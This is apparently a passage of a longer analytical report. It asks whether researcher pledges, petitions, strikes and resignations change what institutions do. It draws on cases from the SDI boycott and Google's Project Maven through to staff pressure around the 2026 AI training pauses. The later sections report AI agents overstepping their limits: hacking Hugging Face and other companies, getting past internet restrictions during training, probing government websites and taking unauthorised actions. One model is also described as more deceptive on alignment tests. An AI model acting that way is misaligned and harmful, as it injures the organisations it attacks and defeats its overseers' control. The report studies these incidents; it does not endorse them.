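The budget kept growing until 1990, so the pledge did not stop or shrink SDI. Growth slowed sharply after 1986, which is what Kogut wanted. But Congress had already refused 22% of the request for fiscal 1985, before the pledge existed. If it had granted the same 78% in 1987 and 1988, the programme would have received about $1 billion more in total. That figure roughly measures the combined effect of everything that made Congress less generous in the boycott's best years, including a new federal deficit-reduction law and the size of the requests.

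SDI's critics also had technical evidence to offer Congress. In March 1987 two senators reported, after interviews with more than 60 SDI researchers, that any system the country could build soon would stop at most 16% of Soviet warheads. A month later the American Physical Society concluded in a study that it would take at least ten years of research just to find out whether lasers and similar weapons could work. Reports like these probably did more than the pledge to persuade members of Congress who cared about the engineering.

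The pledge came earlier, though, and showed that doubts were widespread. Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, who ran the programme, said in autumn 1985 that only a few diehards opposed it. A year later he admitted to "losing a little bit" and said the opponents' campaign to sign up scientists was "having a lot of impact". His admission is better evidence than the organisers' own claims, since he had no reason to flatter them. By October 1987 his office was again denying any impact. Congressional aides thought the boycott had mattered but couldn't separate its effect from that of other scientific criticism.

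A poll of 549 randomly chosen physicists in 1986 found that 54% considered SDI a step in the wrong direction and 29% did not. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, paid for the poll, but an independent firm conducted the interviews. Of the physicists polled, 77% favoured basic laboratory research on SDI, the work the academic signers were refusing to do. Many signers may therefore have objected less to the research than to the way the administration would use their names.

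According to Congressional Budget Office figures, the administration planned in 1987 to request $9.8 billion for SDI in 1992. Congress granted $4.1 billion that year, when the Soviet Union was collapsing and Reagan had been out of office for nearly three years. In May 1993 the defence secretary announced the "end of the Star Wars era" and renamed the SDI office, according to Congress's auditing arm, GAO (1993). The programme had cost more than $30 billion without producing Reagan's shield. The boycott contributed somewhat to the programme's decline by making Congress sceptical early on, but the laws of physics and the end of the Cold War contributed much more.

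### The Göttingen declaration

In April 1957, eighteen prominent West German physicists and chemists published a declaration against arming their country with nuclear weapons. The chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, had just described tactical nuclear weapons as little more than a development of artillery. The signers wanted West Germany to give up nuclear weapons of every kind, and said they would not help make, test or use them. They said they would continue to work on peaceful nuclear energy.

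The Göttingen Eighteen were a much larger share of the people needed for a West German bomb project than the SDI signers were of the people needed for SDI. They included Otto Hahn, who had co-discovered nuclear fission, and Werner Heisenberg, who had worked on Germany's wartime uranium project. Building a West German bomb without them and their students would have been very difficult.

Science for the People overstates the declaration's effect in saying that it "completely killed" the government's atomic bomb project. West Germany had already promised its allies in 1954 that it would not make nuclear weapons on its territory, and the dispute in 1957 was mainly about giving its army weapons that could carry American warheads. Parliament approved those weapons in March 1958, and no German physicist had to build anything. Adenauer's government also held secret talks with France and Italy about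 developing nuclear weapons together. The talks continued after the declaration and ended when Charles de Gaulle returned to power in France.

The physicists helped start a large public debate, and their refusal may have made a national bomb look less practical. But their government could get much of what it wanted from an ally, just as an AI company could license a model from a rival if its own staff refused to train one.

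### KAIST and autonomous weapons

In February 2018 KAIST, a leading South Korean university, opened a centre for military uses of AI with the arms company Hanwha Systems. That April more than fifty AI researchers from about thirty countries, led by Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, said they would boycott all parts of KAIST, neither visiting it nor hosting its staff, until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control.

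KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, gave that assurance almost immediately, and the researchers called off the boycott within a week. No other pledge considered here produced such a quick response, and the boycott almost certainly caused it. Yet Shin said that the university had never intended to build such weapons. The centre stayed open and Hanwha remained its partner, so he may have given up only the option of building them later.

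The signers worked elsewhere, so they supplied almost none of the skill KAIST needed for the centre. Their leverage came from the value of their collaboration to the rest of the university. A KAIST chemistry professor, for example, might have been angry to lose foreign visitors over a weapons centre he had nothing to do with. Researchers outside an AI company could try something similar by refusing to review its papers or recommend students for its jobs, but a company whose main product is commercial would probably mind less than a university.

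Three months later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technology, published a pledge about autonomous weapons in general. Its signers promised to "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of weapons that select and attack people without human intervention. About 2,400 people and more than 150 organisations signed at the launch. DeepMind was one of them, although its owner, Google, has since signed a classified contract with the Pentagon.

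The signers included many of the best-known people in AI, but hardly any large arms manufacturers. Less famous engineers could add target recognition to a drone, often by adapting software that civilian researchers had published. By the end of 2025, governments had still not agreed on a binding treaty, and both sides in the war in Ukraine were using drones with some ability to find targets themselves. Investors were also funding the work, and by mid-2025 they valued Anduril, an American maker of military drones and software, at about $30 billion. The pledge may have kept some talented people out of these companies, but it's hard to find any weapon that it stopped or delayed.

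### Mirror life

The molecules in living things come in left-handed or right-handed forms, and nearly all life uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that it could spread through people, animals and plants. They recommended that nobody try to create one unless new evidence showed it would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for the attempt.

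Some of the people who signed the article had wanted to do this work. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been trying to build a mirror cell and stopped when she learned of the danger. Her group was one of the few with the skills to make serious progress towards one. In her case, an argument about the danger clearly changed her mind, and the commitment came afterwards.

Nobody has reported making a mirror organism. That is little evidence that the commitment worked, since the scientists thought one was at least ten years away even if people tried to make it. The scientists also gave up very little money by making the commitment. Mirror-image molecules may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make small ones without a living mirror cell.

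The earlier steps toward a mirror cell are more contentious. Ribosomes assemble proteins, and a mirror-image ribosome would let chemists make larger mirror proteins for medicine, but it would also bring a mirror cell closer. Biologists who agree that nobody should make the cell have argued since 2025 about whether to forbid the ribosome too. Adamala could give up a whole line of research with a clear conscience, but a chemist who wants the ribosome for drugs would be giving up something valuable.

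### A pledge to refuse frontier AI work

The table compares the five cases with a pledge that researchers might make not to advance the most capable AI models.

| Pledge | Were the signers the people needed? | Could others do the work? | Was the forbidden work clearly defined? | Were commercial rewards large? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDI, 1985–86 | Few were | Yes | Yes, by who paid for it | For contractors, but not for most signers |
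| Göttingen, 1957 | Yes, for a German bomb | An ally could supply weapons | Yes | No |
| KAIST, 2018 | No | Yes | Partly | Modest |
| Autonomous weapons, 2018 | Few were | Yes | Partly | Yes, and growing |
| Mirror life, since 2024 | Some were | Only a few laboratories | Yes for the organism, not for earlier steps | Not yet |
| Frontier AI | Only if developers' own staff sign | Yes for most posts | Not yet | Very large |

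By late 2026, nobody seems to have launched a pledge to refuse frontier AI work, although one was proposed on LessWrong that May. A widely signed statement of October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. It did not ask signers to refuse any work themselves, so an employee could sign it and still start a training run. In his letter, Yoshua Bengio does ask researchers to leave, but they don't have to promise anything.

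University researchers could organise a pledge like Gronlund and Wright's now. Thousands might sign, since many professors have no plans to train a frontier model and couldn't afford to. For the same reason, developers would lose little labour. A pledge by doctoral students never to apply to these companies might affect them more, because they are growing so fast that they constantly need new people. Even then, by the formula, a company with five good applicants for each junior post would fill every post unless more than 80% refused.

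For the few people who can run the largest training runs, however, k may be close to one. But their whole job is training frontier models, so promising not to do it would mean resigning, as Hohenberg said of laboratory scientists and SDI. They would also lose far more than a government physicist could have lost in 1986, perhaps including millions of dollars in shares. The only signers with much power to slow the work are therefore those who would lose the most by signing.

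SDI's opponents also had an advantage that AI researchers lack. The programme had one customer, and Congress voted publicly on its budget every year. Professors who did none of the programme's work could still hope to cut its funding by making it look foolish. A frontier developer gets its money from investors and paying users, who can see for themselves that the models work. A large pledge might still influence politicians who are considering rules for AI, and would probably have more effect on them than on the companies' laboratories. It would need signers whom politicians can't easily dismiss as having nothing to lose.

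A pledge for AI researchers would also be harder to word than the 1985 pledge against SDI funding. Signers in 1985 could easily tell whether money came from the SDI office, but the pledge let them accept Air Force money for the same laser. Barrett went further than the pledge required and refused both. In 1987, a group of biologists and others started a pledge against chemical and biological weapons research, which was broader but harder to apply. Its signers promised not to "engage knowingly" in research that would further such weapons, whoever funded it. But the biologist Jonathan King, who helped to start the campaign, argued that defensive and offensive programmes need the same experiments. A researcher studying vaccines for the army could therefore sign sincerely and still do work that King thought the pledge should forbid.

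A promise not to "advance AI capabilities" has this second problem, because safety and capabilities work overlap. A promise not to work for certain named companies would be as clear as the SDI pledge, but it would not cover start-ups founded later. Signers could instead refuse to help with any training run above a stated amount of computing power. Staff would know whether they were breaking that promise, but improved methods would soon let smaller runs produce equally capable models.

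AI researchers could try a narrower pledge, modeled on the mirror-life commitment. Biologists pledged not to create one kind of organism while it was still years away and before any company depended on it. AI researchers could likewise refuse to build a particular design before it becomes valuable, such as the models with hidden reasoning that Mikita Balesni wanted companies to avoid. Only specialists could build them at first, and a researcher could refuse that project without giving up her career. But the pledge would stop little else, since developers could keep training larger models of existing kinds. If the forbidden design turned out to be much better, each signer would also be strongly tempted to reconsider.

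## Google staff and military AI: whether a concession lasts

Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, after thousands of its staff protested against a Pentagon contract. It dropped the promise in February 2025, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks. Staff who wanted to protect a pause might also have to hold their employer to it long after the protest that won it.

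### Project Maven

Fortune (2018) reported that the US deputy defence secretary, Bob Work, started Project Maven in April 2017 to bring AI into military intelligence. Google helped software recognise objects in drone footage, so that analysts had less video to watch. The engineer Liz Fong-Jones drew colleagues' attention to the project in an internal blog post, according to AI Now Institute's *The Great Google Revolt*. Many engineers feared that the military would use the technology to choose people to kill. Laura Nolan, an engineer in Dublin, took her objections to one of her directors, who replied, "We have to do this because of shareholder value" (Irish Independent's *Why I had to leave Google and fight against killer robots*). She left the company in 2018.

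About 4,000 employees signed a petition saying Google should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned in protest. Those figures come from a Bloomberg column by Parmy Olson, relayed in Investor.bg's *Google направи опасен завой и се насочи към AI за военни цели*. In June 2018 Google told staff it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019.

A dozen resignations could hardly have hurt a company of about 85,000 people, so Google was probably responding more to the protest than to the resignations. The petition embarrassed the company publicly and gave managers reason to think that more people might leave, including some they didn't want to lose.

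Days later, Google published AI principles. It said it would not design or deploy AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It kept the right to do other work for armed forces. That October it dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) credits the principles for the withdrawal, although Google also said at the time that it lacked some of the certifications the contract required.

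The protest kept Google out of Project Maven for years, but the Pentagon continued the project without it. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armed forces, took over much of the work, and its Maven system now helps military staff identify potential targets, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70* cites an estimate that 20 people using Maven can do targeting work that once took 2,000. By early 2026, the system was using a model from Anthropic.

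### How the promise wore away

Some of the protest's leaders soon left. In November 2018, Meredith Whittaker, an AI researcher who had opposed Maven, helped organise a walkout by 20,000 Google employees over sexual harassment. She and three of the other six organisers later resigned, according to a Wired report quoted by Towson University. Two of the four said Google had retaliated against them.

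Meanwhile, Google took on more government work without changing its principles. In 2021 it and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government worth about $1.2 billion. According to HR NEWS, a Google lawyer had warned before the bid that the company would have to accept a non-negotiable contract that favoured the government. Google maintained that the project was not meant for sensitive weapons or intelligence work.

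When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, the agreement ruled out any military or intelligence use of its technology, according to its chief executive, Demis Hassabis. But TIME reported in 2024 that Google was selling cloud services that included DeepMind's AI to armed forces. In May of that year, nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking Google to drop its military contracts. They were about 5% of DeepMind's staff, according to GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind*.

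On 4 February 2025 Google published new principles that dropped its bans on weapons and surveillance. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, but Alex Turner, then a safety researcher at DeepMind, recalls in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that Hassabis later said "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner replies that this contradicts the announcement. Google now asks whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms. Turner objects that people commit to a principle in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later. Staff would also find the new test hard to enforce, because managers judge the benefits and harms.

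### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept contracts that allowed "any lawful use" of their models. According to Platformer, Anthropic had been the first frontier developer to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, under a $200 million contract. The company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or for weapons that kill without human control. In late February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk unless it dropped those limits by the end of that week. The label could stop military contractors from using Anthropic's products in their government work.

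Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees responded with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". They argued that the Pentagon was trying to get each company to give in for fear that the other would, and they asked their leaders to stand together in refusing the two uses that Anthropic had ruled out. This request makes sense in an assurance game, but the signatures showed only what the staff wanted. Neither company's managers had promised anything, and the signers did not threaten to quit.

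Anthropic held to its limits. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the deadline and said the agreement protected the same limits. Some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording, and the Center for AI Safety says the contract allows AI to select and attack targets autonomously. The Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contract and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge called the label "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation".

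Anthropic's managers and many staff at rival companies wanted the same thing, which is about as favourable as conditions get for this kind of pressure. Anthropic kept its rule, but the Pentagon found another supplier within days.

### Google's agreement and the resignations

Google had not yet signed, and Turner spent the spring trying to stop it from doing so. By his account, he thought Google would not care if a hundred random research engineers quit, but might give way if ten stars, or even one, were ready to leave. He focused on Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, who had signed the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to act on their behalf.

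Turner avoided relying on a larger group of senior staff because he thought Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, could easily break it up. Pichai could offer the most senior members retention bonuses of, say, $15 million. If a few accepted, the others would no longer know who was still willing to leave, and each would doubt that they could change anything by quitting alone.

In March, Dean and other Google employees signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. The New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were already reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven, and that the brief added to their worries that Google might back out again. So staff pressure from eight years earlier was still having some effect, though on the Pentagon rather than on Google.

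Dean did not publicly threaten to leave, and Turner guesses that he didn't privately either. Turner had written a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight. Hassabis asked senior policy staff to evaluate it, but Turner never got an assessment from them. Senior managers kept telling him that Google would not sign an "all lawful use" deal.

On 27 April more than 600 employees asked Pichai to refuse all classified military work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reported that they included more than twenty directors and vice-presidents. Google signed the agreement within hours and described it as an amendment to an existing contract. Turner found out from a Signal group at 11:45 that night.

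The Pentagon may now use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement says this should not include domestic mass surveillance, or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Turner argues that the phrase "should not" is not binding.

He left on 9 June with no job to go to, and had turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team. When he published his account in July, he knew of only one other person who had left over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android. Dean left in August, but Turner says no public information connects Dean's departure to the Pentagon.

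Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, resigned in early October. He told the BBC that Google's oversight was not good enough for military and classified work, and that the company seemed to have no right to veto how the Pentagon used its AI. Virgilio's *Italiana Sofia Liguori lascia Google Deepmind per l'uso dell'AI in campo militare* (2026) reports that he also doubted the oversight was good enough for developing superintelligence safely.

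Sofia Liguori, an engineer at Google DeepMind, left the company on 20 October. Her job was to help electricity grids route power more efficiently, but she said the company's growing military work made her ashamed to be there. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, stresses that she left over existing contracts, not fears of an AI apocalypse.

Google replied, according to Financial Express, that it reviews public-sector contracts against its policies and AI principles, and that staff can raise concerns safely through dedicated channels. Google did not address Kirsch's point about a veto.

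None of these people could influence the April decision by leaving, because Google had already made it. Liguori, who had helped to organise a demonstration in February and worked with the union organisers, came to think that petitions were not enough. "We should have gone on strike this year," she said.

Liguori may be right that a strike would have had more effect than the petition, but only if the right people had joined. DeepMind had roughly 4,000 staff in 2024, if 200 people were 5% of them. If the 250 people who petitioned Dean had all worked there and struck for a month, the laboratory would have lost the equivalent of little more than one day's work by its whole staff, assuming equal productivity. Turner thought strikes would be ineffective, partly for this kind of reason. But a strike in March might have deepened the Pentagon's doubts about Google as a supplier. Liguori says many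 colleagues accept the argument that the West must defend itself against Russia and China, so it's unclear how many would have joined her.

### Why 2018 and 2026 ended differently

| | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures on the main petition | About 4,000 (5% of Alphabet's staff) | Over 600 (0.3%) |
| Value of the contract | About $15 million at first | Not public, but Anthropic's was worth $200 million |
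| Were rivals willing to do the work? | Yes | Yes |
| Government threats against companies that refused | None known | Loss of contracts and a supply chain label |
| Earlier dismissals of protesters | None known | 28 to about 50, in 2024 |

The size of the contracts explains little, because Google could have done without either. Maven was worth about $15 million at first, according to emails leaked in 2018, though Google's sales staff hoped it would grow to $250 million a year. If Google's 2026 agreement was worth about as much as Anthropic's, it came to roughly 0.05% of Alphabet's annual revenue.

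Google's competitors were willing to work with the Pentagon both times. More than a hundred companies had attended an industry event about Maven in October 2017, and academics who supported the protest noted that Microsoft and Amazon already had similar contracts. Google still gave way to its staff the first time. Rivals' willingness explains why the Pentagon got what it wanted in both years, but not why Google changed its answer. OpenAI's agreement did mean that Google could no longer hope to hold out alongside both of its main American competitors.

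Government pressure is the most convincing explanation for the April agreement. In 2018 the Pentagon only took its business elsewhere, but in 2026 Google had just watched it also try to damage Anthropic's sales to other companies. Turner had warned managers that Google was vulnerable because of its other government contracts and the antitrust cases against it. In the earlier formula, a threat to the whole business raises C, the cost of giving staff what they want, far above the value of one contract.

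But that threat came a year after Google had removed its ban on weapons work. William Fitzgerald, a former member of Google's policy staff who helped organise the Maven protests, told Olson that the company had for years been under strong pressure to take military contracts. He recalled a deputy defence secretary visiting its cloud headquarters in 2017, when staff there were building the infrastructure for classified projects. The cloud business had apparently wanted this work all along. The 2018 protest delayed the work but didn't remove Google's reasons for doing it, and an AI company that paused under pressure from its staff would probably still have reasons to resume.

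The dismissals of 2024 seem to have frightened Google staff. Google said it had fired employees who occupied offices and made colleagues feel unsafe, but some of those dismissed said many of the people fired had never entered the buildings. Liguori told the BBC that staff were "scared of retaliation" and felt watched. That fear may be one reason the 2026 petition was so much smaller, though its organisers may also have had less time to collect names, and more than twenty senior people still signed it. The firings also unintentionally publicised Project Nimbus, which Liguori first learned about from them.

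Turnover probably did more to weaken the promise itself. Alphabet had about 85,000 employees in early 2018 and about 190,000 by 2026. Even if nobody had left, more than half of the staff in 2026 would have joined after the Maven protest. These newer employees hadn't fought for the promise, and some had presumably come to work on contracts that their predecessors would have opposed.

The 2018 decision was also easier for staff to contest. They knew about the contract, it had an end date, and Google could satisfy them by letting it lapse. In 2026 managers negotiated in private and reassured anyone who asked, so most employees had no clear moment to act.

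### What would make a concession last

Turner concludes that society can't rely on ethical people to stand firm, and that it needs binding contracts, independent auditors, review bodies that managers can't quietly dissolve, and eventually laws. His own proposal for such a body is a panel of seven people, two of them from the cloud business, that would advise Google's leaders on contracts. The leaders could overrule the panel, but a yearly report to all AI staff would disclose it. To abolish the panel, they would have to give notice and reveal any breaches it had found that Google had not fixed.

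The notice requirement may be the most useful part for staff, because it gives them a date to organise around. For example, a company that wanted to end a pause early might have to tell its employees thirty days before it restarted training. Staff's conditional pledge to stop work could then take effect on the day of the notice. A yearly report would be too slow, since a company could break a six-month pause and release the resulting model before the report came out.

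The weak point in Turner's plan is that the chief scientist would choose the panel. Dean held that job when Turner wrote the plan but had left by August, and his successor might have picked people who approved everything. An outside body such as METR could share the right to appoint members, provided the company couldn't replace that body whenever the two disagreed.

Google could also rewrite its 2018 principles without anyone else's consent, because they were its own policy. A contract with outside evaluators would give them a right to object. But a contract can't bind an unwilling party forever, as the Pentagon showed when it cancelled its agreement with Anthropic. A law would bind Google's rivals too, so Google couldn't use the excuse that one of them would do the work anyway.

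How much of this a pause needs depends on how long the promise has to last. Google's ban on weapons work lasted six years and eight months, far longer than any pause the three hundred are likely to demand. If 18% of them left each year, the rate estimated earlier for OpenAI, more than 270 would still be there at the end of a six-month pause to defend it. But a company that promises to pause once models reach some dangerous capability may not have to do so for years. After five years at that rate, only about 110 would remain. They could ask each new recruit to sign the original letter, and managers would then see every year how many people were still prepared to act on it.

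## Whether staff pressure produced the pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each halted some of their work on more capable models in 2026, while their staff were protesting. More than a thousand employees of frontier developers signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July, and Jacob Coxon of Anthropic and David Robinson of OpenAI later resigned and publicly attacked their employers. The protests did not necessarily cause the pauses, because the companies had also just discovered that their models were breaking into other organisations' computers, which was a good reason to stop training even without staff pressure.

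### What the companies stopped

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. On 18 August the company announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards by trial and error. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

Anthropic revealed a similar pause at the end of August. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which its Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions. Anthropic also halted external cybersecurity evaluations. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security,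 reliability and privacy work, and that each team had to meet set security criteria before going back.

OpenAI's next halt was broader. After an agent got past internet restrictions during a training run on 20 September, the company said it would stop training its most capable models, testing them, or running them with tools, the Press Trust of India reported. The Associated Press linked the halt to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had done badly on tests of alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and was more deceptive, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. OpenAI released a different model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the next day.

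Dario Amodei announced Anthropic's second pause on 30 November. In his statement, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he said Anthropic wanted better alignment and security for its next generation of models "than we had at that time", so it put off pretraining from November to January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic also suspended general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at spotting misuse. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* adds that the company moved more than 100 people from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security. It also now waits 14 days before using a new model for research on the next one's capabilities.

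| Announced in 2026 | Company | What it stopped | Reason | Restarted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning | Break-in at Hugging Face | Yes, by 28 August |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Training of unreleased models, external cyber evaluations | Unauthorised actions by its models | Training, after several weeks |
| Late September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models, and their use with tools | Agents evading restrictions | At least partly, by November |
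| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, general release of frontier models | A higher safety standard | Pretraining due in January |

OpenAI's September halt was still in force on 4 October, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November, so it had almost certainly restarted some of the work by then, though perhaps not all of it.

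### Coxon and Robinson

Coxon had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He resigned in early September, about ten weeks before Anthropic's record stock-market listing, and gave up unvested shares. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

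Two senior colleagues supported him without resigning. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another research lead, said "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*.

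*The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) reports that Coxon's post got 159 million views and Hubinger's reply another 41 million. Hubinger had been saying similar things for years to a much smaller audience. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, thinks the break-in at Hugging Face and OpenAI's recent mathematical results had made the public more willing to listen. Coxon had also arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal. Lambert believes a substantial group of employees at frontier developers hold similar views, though he isn't sure they are a majority.

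Robinson left OpenAI around the start of October after three and a half years. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier releases and led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. In an essay in The Atlantic, he blamed the company's culture. He argued that OpenAI's approach of releasing systems, finding problems and then improving its safeguards guarantees periodic failures, which are growing as the models become more capable.

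He wanted AI companies to plan as carefully as the people who run nuclear power stations and busy airports. As far as he knew, none of his colleagues had ever worked on aircraft safety or preventing reactor meltdowns. He also wanted new science to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching, and he wanted it before anyone builds significantly more capable ones. That is close to asking for a pause, though without a date or a test for when it should end.

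Joshua Achiam, who still worked at OpenAI, called the core of this criticism "substantial and correct", according to Zvi Mowshowitz. A company spokesman replied that OpenAI already paused training or held back models when it needed to slow down. Robinson had hired a public relations firm, but said the decision to speak out was his alone. He resigned the same week OpenAI fired three safety researchers, but Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) notes that TechCrunch reported no connection.

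### Which pauses the protests came before

Neither resignation can explain the August pauses, because both companies had announced them before Coxon left. Robinson resigned too late to explain OpenAI's September halt or its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. Coxon resigned about two weeks before the September halt, but the first reports of a Senate investigation came out around the same time, and an agent then got past its restrictions. Anthropic's six-week delay is the only pause that followed both resignations.

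The July petition came before all of these announcements. In her article on Coxon, Nolan describes the growing worry among AI researchers and the petition it produced, and says that OpenAI and Anthropic paused training "partly in response to this". She doesn't say how she knows, and in the same sentence she says the companies paused while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions. Managers could also have given the signers the preparatory work they asked for without stopping any training.

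OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra was more clearly a response to staff. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes it to safety concerns "voiced by its researchers". If Jain's account is right, those researchers were mostly reporting bad test results, which was their job. Hirschman would have called this "voice", and it seems to have worked without anyone threatening to leave. But it stopped only one release, and OpenAI had another model ready the next day.

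Coxon resigned only days before Amodei published his September essay calling for a slowdown, so the resignation might have prompted it. But Amodei gave two different reasons. AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly that summer, and he feared that in six to twelve months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He had dismissed earlier proposals to slow down because nobody could have learned much about alignment from the weak models of 2023.

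Amodei seems to have been moving in this direction before the petition. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in June Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI, while OpenAI argued that elected governments should set the rules. Coxon may have made Amodei's essay more urgent, or easier to publish, but he probably didn't change Amodei's mind.

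### Incidents, rules and rivals

Security incidents best explain the two companies' halts in August and September. Incidents preceded each halt, and the measures that followed fit a security problem. They included moving product engineers to security and setting security criteria for their return.

Incidents don't always lead to a pause, though. Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had hacked into three companies during a test in May. It then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, a partisan website. Weaker staff pressure could explain why Google didn't pause, since the July petition got less support at Google DeepMind than at OpenAI or Anthropic. But the attack by OpenAI's agents was much larger than Google's incidents, and Amodei had called publicly for a slowdown. With only three companies to compare, it is hard to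 tell which difference mattered.

The companies' safety rules explain some of the decisions, especially the one on GPT-6.1 Astra. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites a spokesperson as saying that OpenAI later adopted further requirements that could slow its releases. This explanation overlaps with staff pressure because employees like Robinson wrote the rules. A researcher who writes a strict release test into company policy may stop a model a year later without persuading anyone, if managers keep the policy.

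There is less evidence that government pressure led to the August pauses. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar did not announce their bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI until early September, and Newton doubted that it would become law. News that Senator Josh Hawley was investigating the Hugging Face attack broke on September 10. Some in Washington disliked the researchers' influence. A source close to the administration told Curi that the researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy.

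Anthropic's delay may have had more to do with a wish to shape future laws. Amodei presented the company's voluntary steps as a way to show that it believed in the principles he wants Congress to adopt. Anthropic's 14-day wait, for example, is a shorter version of the 60- to 90-day wait he wants the law to require. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post noticed that the delay would end around when the new Congress took its seats.

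Stock-market listings could have pushed the companies toward a pause or away from one. Anthropic filed confidentially for its listing in June, and OpenAI was preparing one too. A company about to sell shares doesn't want to tell investors that its next product will be late, but it also doesn't want its agents to attack another company around the time of the sale. If the delay mentioned in Anthropic's October filing was the same one, managers had decided on it before the listing and before the essay.

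Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, suggested that Anthropic had less to lose by slowing down than before. OpenAI had slowed by about as much that autumn because of its own safety problems, and Chinese developers were finding it harder to train their models on American ones. In the earlier formula, both would lower C, the lead that Anthropic loses by pausing. Amodei could then accept a six-week delay that he might have refused a year earlier, even if nobody at Anthropic had complained.

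### The risk that nobody mentions

Curi describes researchers who complicated their employers' deals with the government, but no group that threatened to quit unless managers paused. Coxon and Robinson had already resigned when they published their criticisms, so those weren't threats to quit either.

Managers can still respond to the risk of resignations when no one has threatened to quit. The OpenAI investor described this kind of pressure in telling Curi that chief executives must put safety first to keep their best researchers. An executive who expects several key people to leave after the next security failure may order a pause before those people write, or even discuss, a letter.

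A fairly small number of expected departures could justify a short pause. In the earlier example, a company with a thousand researchers would lose nine months of lead if three hundred left. If the loss is proportional, each departure shortens the lead by 0.03 months. Suppose managers expect fifty extra resignations over the next year if they carry on at full speed, and none if they delay the next model by six weeks. The fifty resignations would shorten the lead by 1.5 months, slightly more than the delay would. To justify a six-month pause in the same way, managers would have to expect to lose two hundred people.

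Managers had reason to worry about staff discontent. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Many employees no longer believed that their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely, and some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Others feared that executives would choose profit over safety. But Curi's sources said executives were also adapting to a public backlash against AI and closer scrutiny of safety incidents, which would have given them reason to change course even if their staff had been content.

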